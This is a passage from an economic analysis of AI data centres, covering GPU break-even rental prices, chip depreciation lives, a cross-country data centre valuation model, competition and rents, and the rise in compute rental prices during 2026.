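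Suppose the servers last five years and the building fifteen, both lose value evenly, and customers pay for 70% of the hours. The required return is 12% before tax, the middle of the range that the CMA calculated for large cloud companies. Then the yearly cost per GPU is:

- Servers and networking: $52,000 × (12% + 20%) = $16,640
- Building and power equipment: $24,000 × (12% + 6.7%) = $4,480
- Running costs: $1,400

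The total is $22,520. Dividing it by 6,132 paid hours gives a break-even price of $3.67.

This is the price for the first year. As the equipment loses value, the owner has less money tied up in it and needs a smaller return, so the break-even price falls to $2.73 by the fifth year. To break even at a constant price, the owner would have to charge about $3.16. These figures leave out sales staff, customer support and interest during construction.

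The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even price in the first year |
|---|---|
| Base case | $3.67 |
| Chips last 3 years | $4.80 |
| Chips last 4 years | $4.10 |
| Chips last 6 years | $3.39 |
| Customers pay for 50% of hours | $5.14 |
| Customers pay for 90% of hours | $2.86 |
| Required return of 8% | $3.18 |
| Required return of 16% | $4.17 |
| Electricity price doubles | $3.86 |

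Utilisation has such a large effect because nearly all the costs stay the same when a GPU is idle. An owner whose customer has agreed to pay for every hour, used or not, can therefore accept a much lower price than one that rents out GPUs by the hour. The required return matters most to neoclouds, which usually pay more to borrow than hyperscalers do.

Epoch AI's own total of $8.5 billion a year works out at about $2.75 per GPU-hour. The total rises to $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, so the life of the chips is the most important uncertainty in that estimate too.

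### Why better chips make older ones worth less

Customers pay for the work a GPU does, so a better chip lowers what they will pay for an older one. Lee and Greenbaum assume that a Rubin GPU costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and uses 3 kilowatts. At their prices, its share of the building and the power supply adds $54,000. The same calculation gives a break-even price of about $6.20 an hour, 1.7 times that of the older GPU.

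If a Rubin GPU did three times as much work as an old GPU, its owner could do an hour of the old GPU's work for about $2.06. Once enough Rubin chips were available, competition would pull the old GPU's rental price down towards that level. The old GPU's owner would keep renting it out, because running it costs only about 23 cents per paid hour, but would earn less than an ordinary return on the purchase price.

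Scarcity can delay this, because customers still need old chips while there are too few new ones, just as steelmakers needed high-cost Chinese ore. If demand grows faster than supply, an old chip can even gain value. Lee and Greenbaum found that rental prices for two older Nvidia models, the A100 and H100, were high enough to suggest lives of five to six years or more. They add that these prices may only reflect an extreme shortage of compute.

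A shortage of power can shorten a chip's useful life. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) gives the example of a 50-megawatt data centre that cannot get more electricity. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, the owner can double output only by replacing the old ones.

Whether it pays to replace a GPU depends on how much the old and new chips would each earn after costs. Suppose an old GPU earns $8,000 a year after running costs, and a new one in its place would earn $25,000 a year but cost $20,000 a year to own and run, leaving $5,000. The owner should keep the old GPU until it earns less than $5,000 a year after running costs, then replace it, even though it still easily covers those costs.

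### Do GPUs last three years or six?

GPUs seldom wear out within six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 at eight years. Zeoli also disputes a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year, which is based on 220 interruptions that Meta recorded in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Those interruptions were caused by GPUs or their memory, and a restart fixes most memory errors. At a research cluster with about a thousand newer GPUs, operators replaced only six, or 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year.

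Amazon, Google and Microsoft once depreciated servers over three or four years, but all three used six years by 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon then cut the period for some servers to five years, starting in 2025, and retired others early, which cost it $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Amazon attributed both decisions to faster technological change, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta instead lengthened its period to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

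Microsoft said in July 2026 that it would extend the assumed life of its data centre buildings from 15 to 25 years (Fortune, 2026). On $12 billion of buildings, this would cut yearly depreciation from $800 million to $480 million without changing what Microsoft spends. The longer life may be optimistic for AI buildings. According to Lee and Greenbaum, developers are finding that data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

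Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks GPUs really get replaced every two to three years. He estimates that large technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they find the chips stay useful for that long, according to the National Law Review.

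Research Affiliates, an investment firm, argues that AI chips have a useful life of about three years. It compared a GPU's rental revenue with the sum of its running costs, five-year depreciation and an 8% return on its remaining book value. Revenue comfortably exceeded this total for three years but fell short in the fourth. If chips last three years, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that four hyperscalers were expected to invest in 2026 would add to their capital. The rest would replace obsolete capital.

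A shortfall in the fourth year does not show that the chip should have been written off after three. Its owner has already spent the purchase price, and large profits in the early years can make up for smaller ones later. Research Affiliates also relied partly on a spot price of less than $1 an hour for the H100 in early 2026, although rental indexes had been at $2–3 the previous December and compute prices rose sharply during 2026.

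Zeoli makes a better criticism of six-year schedules, that a GPU earns much more in its early years than in its later ones. Suppose the servers in the break-even example last six years, but the income left to pay for them falls by 25% each year. For the owner to earn a 12% return, that income must start at about $21,100 per GPU. The servers then lose 29% of their value in the first year, but six-year accounting records a loss of only 17%. This makes the owner's reported profit about $6,200 per GPU too high that year, even though six years is the correct life. The break-even price starts at about $4.40 an hour and falls to $1.60 by the sixth year.

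Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, also finds the companies' assumed lives reasonable. He is more concerned about two American accounting rules. Companies do not have to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so a short-lived part can share a schedule with longer-lived ones. And when a company changes its estimate of an asset's life, it adjusts only future charges. A company that depreciates a $60,000 server over six years charges $10,000 a year. If it finds after three years that the server has only one year left, it must charge the remaining $30,000 in the fourth year. Had it used the correct four-year life from the start, it would have charged $15,000 every year.

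The dispute continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replied that old chips that still work prove neither that the accounts are right nor that the investment pays. He is right about both, since an owner with no better use for the space and power would keep running a chip that had lost 90% of its value. The evidence so far supports a working life of five or six years for most GPUs, with much of their value lost early.

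### Carnegie's model of a 100-megawatt data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same data centre in ten countries: the UK, France, Germany, Finland, the United States, Canada, India, Australia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The data centre has a capacity of 100 megawatts, uses GB200 GPUs and operates for twelve years, including a year to reach full capacity. Its owner, a hyperscaler, pays for it out of its own cash flow and replaces the chips every four years.

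Each GPU initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. Its hourly price then falls as it ages, but each new set of chips is about as profitable as the last. The model discounts future cash flows at 6% a year after inflation, or roughly 10–11% before tax and including inflation, which is near the bottom of the CMA's range. At the end of the twelve years, it adds an estimate of the data centre's remaining value (the terminal value), equal to eight times the centre's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

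The life cycle value, which is the present value of all cash flows after costs, is about $10 billion in the United States. The table shows how much various changes would reduce it.

| Change to the US data centre | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | 877 |
| Opens 12 months late | 543 |
| Opens 6 months late | 353 |
| Opens 3 months late | 178 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
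| Electricity price rises by 50% | 221 |
| Electricity price rises by 25% | 110 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers | 172 |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Federal bonus depreciation ends | 61 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |
| 5% tariff on servers | 43 |
| Natural gas price doubles | 20 |

The tariff figures assume that buyers bear 60% of the tariff. Losses do not rise in proportion to the length of the delay because the model discounts cash by whole years.

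Revenue matters more than anything else in the table except a long delay. Raising it by 5% would increase the value by about 8.5%, or $850 million. Building in the UAE, the best location, instead of the United States adds only 3.5%.

The countries differ mainly in time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. The estimates are 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each is the average of two times, one for projects that generate power on site until a grid connection is ready and one for projects that wait for the grid. In the United States these are 18 and 30 months.

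The UAE ranks first for value and the United States second, followed by Finland and Canada, then India. Germany is last. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less to build and fifth if they took a year longer. India would rise to second if it built a year faster.

These rankings leave out the war with Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled separately. In a short war, with a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and expensive insurance, the UAE's value falls to 1.7% below that of the United States. In a longer war, with a one-year delay, 20% higher construction costs and insurance twice as expensive, the UAE's value falls to 7.8% below and its rank drops to sixth. The longer scenario now seems closer to what has happened, since attacks in the region continued into the autumn.

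Location matters little because chips cost about the same everywhere. McKinsey modelled a 100-megawatt data centre whose owner rents out space and power to customers with their own servers, and found that electricity prices and cooling needs explained the regional differences in cost. Both results can be right, because an owner that doesn't buy the chips spends a much larger share of its budget on electricity.

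The Carnegie ranking also assumes that revenue is the same in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked prices for an older generation of GPUs, most countries' prices were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. The model's sensitivity to revenue implies that 23% more revenue would raise a data centre's value by nearly 40%. If that premium also applied to new chips and lasted, South Korea would come first despite its slow construction.

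### How much of the $10 billion depends on the assumptions?

The model's data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which implies about 39,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's costs suggest that it would cost about $3 billion to build, and at that rate it would take in that much in about 15 months. The $10 billion is a net present value, so it is an estimate of rent, and it results mostly from the starting price of $10.

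The model's results make it possible to estimate how much. If 5% more revenue adds $850 million, all the revenue contributes about $17 billion, and costs subtract about $7 billion. A starting price of $8 would then reduce the value to $6.6 billion, $6 would reduce it to $3.2 billion, and just over $4 would reduce it to zero. That last price is close to the break-even prices calculated above, although the Carnegie model uses a shorter chip life and a lower required return.

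Phillips-Robins and colleagues based the $10 on CoreWeave's May 2026 price of $10.50, the lowest they found for renting a GB200 GPU without a long commitment. Hyperscalers can often charge more than neoclouds, but large customers with multi-year contracts pay less. A price quoted during a shortage may also be a poor guide to the next twelve years, and the model applies similar economics to chips the owner will buy in four and eight years.

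The terminal value extends the same assumption further into the future. Carnegie does not give the average earnings behind it, but $1.5 billion a year would be consistent with revenue that starts at $2.4 billion and falls as chips age. Eight times those earnings is $12 billion. Discounted over about 14 years, including construction, that is worth roughly $5 billion today, or half of the total.

Earnings before depreciation are a generous basis for valuing this kind of business because they leave out the cost of replacing the GPUs and servers, about $500 million a year for this data centre. By the end of the twelve years, the third set of chips would also need replacing. Without a terminal value, the data centre would still be worth about $5 billion at $10 an hour, but its value would fall to zero at a starting price of about $6. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise caution about the terminal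 value. They also calculated the return on the twelve years alone and found that revenue still mattered much more than location or costs.

The assumed price also affects the finding about delay. Putting off every payment by a year at a discount rate of 6% reduces present value by 5.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the $543 million loss. If the data centre were worth $3 billion, a year's delay would cost only about $170 million, much less than a doubling of the electricity price. The delay and the doubling would cost the same at a starting price of about $8.80. *EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025), a simpler estimate by the consultancy CRA, found that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner, whereas Carnegie's estimate is at least 100% more. CRA assumed a capital cost of only $12 million per megawatt, which made the loss from waiting much smaller.

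However, delay could cost far more than Carnegie estimates if the high prices are temporary. In its model, a data centre that opens a year late earns the same rents, just a year later. If the shortage ended on the same date regardless, the owner would never recover that year of rents. At a price of $10 an hour and a break-even price of $3.67, the lost rents would be about $1.5 billion before tax, nearly three times the loss in the model.

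## Why might competition hold data centre returns to an ordinary level?

Any company with enough money, chips and electricity can build an AI data centre, and many customers can choose between owners. If that stays true, companies will keep building until they expect a new data centre to earn only an ordinary return, and suppliers of scarcer inputs will collect the rents. This argument is strong for the building and its chips over several years, but weaker for the software that cloud companies sell with their compute. Even if it is right, owners can still earn large temporary profits while chips or electricity are short.

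### Six premises

The argument rests on these premises:

1. A newcomer can buy every important input, including chips, servers, buildings and electricity.
2. Many companies have the money and skill to enter the business.
3. Suitable sites exist in many countries.
4. Customers treat compute from different owners as a close substitute.
5. Large customers can build their own data centres if owners charge too much.
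6. If data centres earn a surplus, suppliers of scarcer inputs can raise their prices.

*The commoditization of AI models and compute* (Frawley, 2026), published by RBC Wealth Management, compares compute with oil, gas and electricity. Whole economies depend on these products, but rapid growth in interchangeable supply tends to reduce the returns from selling them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that competition reduces the return on computing equipment because anyone can rent broadly similar chips, while owners of AI models earn a lasting rent. Because the paper assumes this, its results cannot confirm it.

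Harris Kupperman, who compared data centres with shale drilling, expects returns well below an ordinary level. In a passage reprinted by Firstlinks, he writes that he has not seen a single financial model in which a data centre earns a positive return. The Carnegie model, published the same month as his essay, does show a positive return, but that result depends on a starting price of $10 an hour.

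### How new building removes a surplus

Suppose companies expect a GPU-hour to sell for $5 when a new data centre opens, and its full cost is the $3.67 calculated earlier. With 6,132 paid hours a year, each GPU would earn a rent of about $8,200, and a one-gigawatt data centre with 500,000 GPUs would earn about $4.1 billion. That surplus would give other companies a reason to build. Their extra capacity would lower the price, and building would remain attractive until the expected price fell to $3.67.

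Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, express the same idea as an equation. Companies invest until the expected yearly earnings from one more dollar of capital equal its user cost:

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + d

z is productivity in the AI sector, K is its capital stock, and α measures how much output depends on capital. As in the break-even formula, r is the required return and d is depreciation. This version leaves out the chance of further jumps in productivity, which the full model includes.

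If r is 12% and d is 20%, an extra dollar of capital has to earn 32 cents a year. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI productivity would have to rise about 2.7 times to justify the investment forecast for 2027. If it does, and α is one-third, an extra dollar of capital earns about 62 cents a year until new capacity arrives. The additional 30 cents is a quasi-rent. Once the capital stock has also grown 2.7 times, an extra dollar earns 32 cents a year again.

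Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested has zero net present value, so this calculation cannot prove that data centres earn ordinary returns. It does show how new projects can earn ordinary returns while equipment that companies installed before a boom earns high profits.

Free entry also equalises only expected returns, and a builder has to commit its money about two years before a data centre opens. Suppose it thinks strong and weak demand are equally likely, and that the price would be $5.50 if demand is strong and $1.84 if it is weak. The average price of $3.67 gives an ordinary expected return. If demand turns out to be strong, the builder will report a large profit, but part of it is compensation for having risked a large loss.

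Owners with better sites can still earn a differential rent, but it is usually small. Halving the price of electricity would save an owner only about 10 cents per GPU-hour. By comparison, the best mine in the earlier iron ore example produced ore for $70 a tonne less than the marginal mine.

### Who gets the money when chips or sites are scarce?

Suppose a customer pays $4 for a GPU-hour. Providing and running the site costs $1, including an ordinary return for the data centre's owner, which leaves $3 for the chip. The chip seller's costs, spread over the chip's life, are $1 an hour, also including an ordinary return. The data centre owner and the chip seller therefore have $2 of rent to divide between them.

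If there are one million chips and powered sites with room for 1.2 million, some sites will stand empty. Site owners bid against one another for chips until a site earns only $1, so the chip seller can take up to $3.

If the numbers were reversed, 1.2 million chips would compete for room for one million. If several sellers offered equally good chips, competition would push the price of a chip down to $1 an hour, and the site owner would keep $3. A modest change in relative supply would therefore move the entire rent from the chip seller to the site owner.

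Finally, suppose chips are scarce again but the seller charges only $2.50, less than buyers would pay. Site owners who receive chips now keep $1.50.

| | Chip seller receives | Chip seller's rent | Site owner receives | Site owner's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Powered sites are scarce | $1.00 | $0 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Chips are scarce, but the seller rations them | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 |

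The site owner earns the 50 cents in the last row because of its place in the queue for chips, and it would lose that income if the chip seller raised its price. The owner may also have to give up some of the income in advance, for example by paying early or promising to buy more chips than it is sure it needs.

This example is simpler than the real market, where Nvidia has few close rivals. Even if powered sites were the scarcer input, Nvidia could hold back chips to protect its price, and how the rent was divided would depend on bargaining.

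Prices in 2026 show suppliers taking part of the surplus. According to anomalyinvestments, in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion investment in 2026 to higher component prices, particularly for memory. That $25 billion buys no extra capacity. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, warned in *AI in 2026* (2025) that nobody can force near-monopolies such as TSMC and ASML to expand.

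Electricity suppliers have gained too. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* reports that the price of guaranteed generating capacity on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, rose from $28.92 to $333.44 per megawatt-day in four auctions. But at about 2 kilowatts per GPU, the increase adds only about 4 cents to the cost of each GPU-hour that customers pay for. Most of the value of a scarce power connection therefore goes to whoever already has one.

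### Are data centres more like mines or steel mills?

The table applies the three tests from the start of the report.

| | Can rivals copy it at a similar cost? | How soon can new supply arrive? | Is it the scarcest input in its chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | No, because few deposits are as good as those in the Pilbara | Several years, or decades for a remote deposit | Yes, for much of the period after 2003 |
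| Oil | No for cheap Gulf fields, yes for shale wells | Months for shale, years for large fields | Often, especially when OPEC restricts output |
| Leading-edge fabs | No, because experience matters and each new process is difficult | Five to seven years for a new process and its capacity | Yes, together with advanced memory and packaging |
| AI data centres | Mostly, if the builder can get chips and power | About two to three and a half years | Only where powered sites are scarcer than chips |

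Fabs and data centres both contain expensive equipment that a newcomer can order, so they differ mainly in the skill needed to run them. According to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, TSMC makes more than 90% of all AI chips. No data centre owner has a comparable share of compute.

democracyofhope, in *Data Center Debacle*, compares data centres with steel mills and refineries, which also need large fixed investments and a steady supply of bought inputs. The comparison with steel is a good one, because in both businesses a newcomer can order the plant but has to compete for a scarcer input. Owners of both also have reason to keep running in a glut.

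However, a steel mill buys ore every month, whereas a data centre buys a chip once and uses it for years. If chip prices rise, an owner that bought earlier can sell compute at the new market price, having paid the old price for its chips. If chip prices fall, the owner still has the chips it bought at the higher price.

A glut of compute should end sooner than a glut of steel. If GPUs last five years and their ages are evenly spread, about a fifth need replacing each year, so capacity would shrink quickly if owners stopped buying. After a boom, the decline would start slowly because most chips would still be fairly new.

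### Do the largest owners have an advantage that lasts?

The data centre business has become more concentrated during the boom. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By Wachter and Wachter's count, xAI and four neoclouds, all newcomers, spent about $38 billion in 2025, a tenth of the $381 billion the five large companies spent.

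A few owners could earn a rent even without an agreement. In the simple model of competition used earlier for chip makers, N equal companies charge N/(N−1) times the cost of an extra unit. With five companies and a cost of $3.67, the price would be $4.59, including 92 cents of rent. With ten companies, it would be $4.08. The model assumes that each company limits its capacity to keep the price up and expects the others to keep theirs unchanged.

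Large cloud companies do not seem to be showing that restraint. Their combined investment is forecast to rise from $226 billion in 2024 to $755 billion in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes the cloud business as an oligopoly in which each expansion by Microsoft leads Amazon to expand, and vice versa. Both are defending a market that the paper put at $250 billion a year, and only companies that could survive large write-offs can afford to take part. A company that builds to protect its other profits may accept less than an ordinary return on the data centre itself.

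Incumbents may also have cheaper equipment. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, a scenario analysis from July 2026, finds that even in 2027, the best year to enter, an entrant's costs are 1.9 to 2 times the lowest price that incumbents can accept. That could discourage newcomers for a while. But if the advantage comes from chips that incumbents bought before memory became expensive, they will lose it when they replace those chips.

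### Cheap finance and early access to chips

In the break-even calculation, an owner that needs an 8% return can charge 49 cents an hour less than one that needs 12%. This seems to give hyperscalers a big advantage, because they borrow at lower rates than neoclouds. Contrary Research reports that neoclouds rely mainly on debt and that lenders heavily discount GPUs as collateral because the chips lose value quickly.

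Some of that advantage is an illusion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes Hyperion, a planned two-gigawatt data centre for Meta. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%. Meta will lease the site for four years at a time, starting in 2029. If Meta leaves early and the property sells for less than a guaranteed amount, it must pay the difference.

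Lenders accepted an interest rate of 6.58% largely because Meta took on the risk that the property would fall in value. That guarantee has a cost, even though the interest rate does not include it. The required return on a data centre should reflect the risk of the project, so an owner with a safe business elsewhere cannot treat its borrowing rate as the whole cost of capital.

Smaller developers can also borrow against a lease to a financially strong tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that long leases to companies such as Meta and Microsoft make projects attractive to lenders whoever owns the building. A futures market could help too by letting owners fix rental income in advance. BCG, a consulting firm, estimates that reliable forward prices for chips and compute would save data centre companies about $26 billion a year in interest.

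Access to chips is a better reason to expect a lasting difference between owners. Hyperscalers have multi-year contracts with TSMC and memory makers, which weakens the assumption that anyone can buy the inputs. But any rent from these contracts lasts only until the shortage ends or the suppliers raise their prices. Nvidia also has a reason to supply smaller owners, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and could buy fewer of Nvidia's.

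### How interchangeable is compute?

Exchanges are beginning to treat compute as a commodity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes futures that the exchange operator CME and the data company Silicon Data announced in May 2026. The standard unit is one hour of an H100 working in a common number format, and fixed ratios convert other chips into that unit. Nodal Exchange and Compute Desk announced a competing contract in September.

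These contracts are fairly weak evidence that customers can switch freely. Traders settle Nodal's contract in cash against a price index, so nobody has to move an AI system between data centres. BCG found that different indexes can give noticeably different prices for the same GPU on the same day. Networking, storage, support and downtime also affect what a customer gets for its money.

Reliability matters most when thousands of GPUs work on one training run, since one failure can interrupt the rest. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a $1.6 million run on 3,000 GPUs, where a provider that recovers from failures in minutes instead of hours could reduce the total cost by 20–25%. The estimate seems to come from Nebius, a neocloud with an interest in selling such a service. A provider that saved a customer 20% of the GPU-hours could charge 25% more per hour without raising the customer's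 bill. But other owners can also buy spare GPUs and write software that swaps them in when others fail, so this premium should shrink as their reliability improves.

Location has a more durable effect on some kinds of work. Users of an AI service may need quick answers or have to keep data in a particular country, so a GPU in Virginia may be a poor substitute for one in Frankfurt. But developers can train models almost anywhere. Stonepeak's *A Data Center Is a Data Center Is a Data Center* says operators look for the cheapest land and the fastest path to power. New sites should therefore compete most directly for training work.

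Customers can also become tied to an owner that already holds their data, specialised software or modified models. According to BCG, custom chips and support agreements also make switching costly. The owner can then charge existing customers more, but rivals will compete to win customers before they are tied in. If an owner expects to earn an extra $10 million from a customer later, it can afford up to $10 million in early discounts, ignoring interest. The later margin then looks like a rent, although the owner has already paid for much of it in discounts.

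### Do long contracts protect owners?

Long contracts now cover much of the market. BCG says customers have committed to about 92% of new data centre capacity before it is built, and only 1% of existing space is vacant. *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave ended 2025 with $66.8 billion of contracted future business.

A contract can preserve a quasi-rent after the shortage that created it has ended. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $4.16 an hour for five years, and the owner would break even at a constant $3.16. Even if new supply lowers the market price in the second year, the owner earns an extra dollar an hour for all five years, as long as the customer can still pay. When the contract ends, the next customer will have no reason to pay so much.

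Contracts also make entry easier. According to Bajarin, Nebius signed a deal with Meta worth up to $27 billion, and IREN has a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. A newcomer can borrow against such a contract before it has a large business. These contracts protect current owners from falling prices, but they also help to finance new capacity, which lowers prices for later owners.

Big customers can respond to high prices by building for themselves, and many already do. The venture capitalist Alex Davis warned in Fortune (2025) that technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta would eventually cut out speculative landlords. A threat to build is less credible from AI developers. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and in practice rely on hyperscalers' ability to borrow. No customer can build quickly enough to escape a shortage that lasts only a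 year, so the ability to build limits long-term prices more than short-term ones.

### Rent from the building, the software or the model

A cloud company may earn a large rent even if its data centres do not. Charging its other businesses the market price for the compute they use can separate the two. Suppose an AI service takes in $7 for each GPU-hour and spends $1 on other costs. If the company could rent that hour to an outsider for $4, the service earns the remaining $2. The data centre's full cost is $3.67 an hour, so it earns a rent of 33 cents. If new supply lowered the market price to $3.67, the data centre's rent would disappear, but the service could still earn $2, or $2.33 if its customers continued to pay $7.

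Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), of the research company SemiAnalysis, found that the operating margin of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rose by 2.13 percentage points in one quarter. They attribute this mainly to customers using Anthropic's model Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Other cloud providers' margins had been flat or falling, although they own similar buildings and many of the same chips, so the increase probably came from the model and Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

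Economists disagree about whether model developers can keep such a rent. Wossnig assumes that owners of the best models can charge a lasting premium, which he sets at 25% of the value that AI work adds, as an illustration. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to prevent this, because switching models can be as simple as changing a setting. They point out that a popular Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million units of output text when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. But many customers still paid for Claude, which suggests that they did not regard the two as close substitutes. Wing, citing SemiAnalysis, says Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. That margin leaves out the cost of training the next model, so Anthropic needs some of it to recover research spending.

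### Cahn's argument since 2024

Cahn made an early and influential argument for expecting ordinary returns in *AI's $600B Question*, published by Sequoia Capital in June 2024. Critics of his earlier work had compared GPUs to railways, which seemed overbuilt until the traffic arrived. He replied that the owner of a track between San Francisco and Los Angeles has some monopoly power, because there is room for only so many tracks. GPU computing, he argued, was by contrast "increasingly turning into a commodity", and new AI clouds kept entering the market.

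Cahn also thought investors were underestimating how quickly better chips would reduce the value of older ones. Nvidia's forthcoming B100 was supposed to offer 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing.

He also wrote that competition almost always pushes prices down to marginal cost in businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, unless they have a monopoly or oligopoly. Returns would then be below ordinary, because prices at marginal cost don't cover fixed costs. The marginal cost of using an existing GPU is only about 23 cents per paid hour. Prices could fall that far in a glut, but nobody would buy new GPUs if they expected prices to stay that low.

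Rental prices at first fell, as Cahn expected. By BCG's figures, an hour on an H100 cost about $8 at the peak in early 2024 and $1.96 in late 2025. But the shortage that Cahn considered almost over in 2024 came back in 2026, and prices rose again. The hyperscalers have also increased their share of compute despite the new entrants.

Demand has grown much faster than his essay suggested. OpenAI's annual revenue was $3.4 billion when he wrote it. Two years later, in *AI's $1.5T Question*, dcahn (2026) cited rumoured revenue of $60 billion a year for Anthropic alone and saw a clearer way to make money from data centres. But spending has grown too, and he now calculates that one year of investment requires $1.5 trillion of revenue from final customers over its lifetime.

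That figure is twice the roughly $750 billion that he expects hyperscalers to invest in 2026, because it allows for a combined margin of 50% for cloud companies and AI developers. Data centre owners could break even on less. In the earlier example, charging $3.16 for five years brings in about 1.3 times the original investment and gives the owner an ordinary return. On $750 billion, that comes to about $960 billion. Customers would also have to cover AI developers' own costs, but their total spending could still be well under $1.5 trillion.

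### Railways and fibre

Even railways, which Cahn treats as the safer investment, often paid their investors poorly despite controlling their routes. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track by the early 1900s but still struggled to pay their debts. The government eventually limited what railways could charge, and farmers kept much of the benefit of cheaper transport.

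MacroBusiness' *Will data centres bleed money?* (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares gained more in under two years than a group of surviving American railway shares did in the 65 years before the Great Depression. However, the comparison counts only capital growth, and railway investors received much of their return as dividends. It also includes only surviving companies, which makes railway returns look better than they were.

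Fibre-optic cable is more like compute, because several companies could lay it between the same cities. After the boom of the late 1990s, many of these companies failed, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. The cables later carried online shopping, video and cloud computing. Van Nieuwerburgh puts telecom investment at about 0.8% of US GDP a year between 1996 and 2003, and railway investment at 2.4% between 1865 and 1890. He projects about 2.8% for AI data centres between 2025 and 2032.

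Kshirsagar thinks AI may turn out better for investors, and worse for everyone else, than railways and phone networks did. Railways could not see which farms were most profitable, and phone companies mostly sold bandwidth to every business at the same rates. But a company such as Microsoft or Google can see how customers use its AI services, launch competing products and charge more as usage grows. If that works, most of the resulting rent will come from its software and market position.

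He also doubts that a crash would leave much of use behind, because he expects AI chips to last only one to three years. That is probably too pessimistic, given evidence that many GPUs work for five or six years or longer. After a crash, new owners could buy the chips cheaply, as happened with fibre, and the buildings and power connections would last even longer.

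## Do the rising compute prices of 2026 show that data centres earn rents?

By one index, the price of renting Nvidia's B200 GPU almost quadrupled between March and December 2026, and even the older H100 became more expensive. Owners who already had chips and could raise their prices made a lot of money. Most of that gain is a quasi-rent, which will shrink as new capacity opens. Owners with long contracts gained little. Companies that are buying chips now are paying more for them, and may open their data centres after the shortage has ended. Sites that already have electricity are more likely to earn a lasting rent, though probably a much smaller one than 2026 prices suggest.

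### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* provides the longest detailed price record for the H100. Its index combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces with a survey of contracts. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a commitment. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of prices.

| H100, dollars per hour | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
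|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

In 2023 AI developers wanted more H100s than they could get. Rental prices then fell for two years as supply grew and owners competed to keep their chips busy. But the middle of the range for a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though most people in the business had expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived in large numbers.

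Demand and supply both contributed to the price rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Contract prices for two common types of memory reached about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre owners delayed or abandoned projects. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

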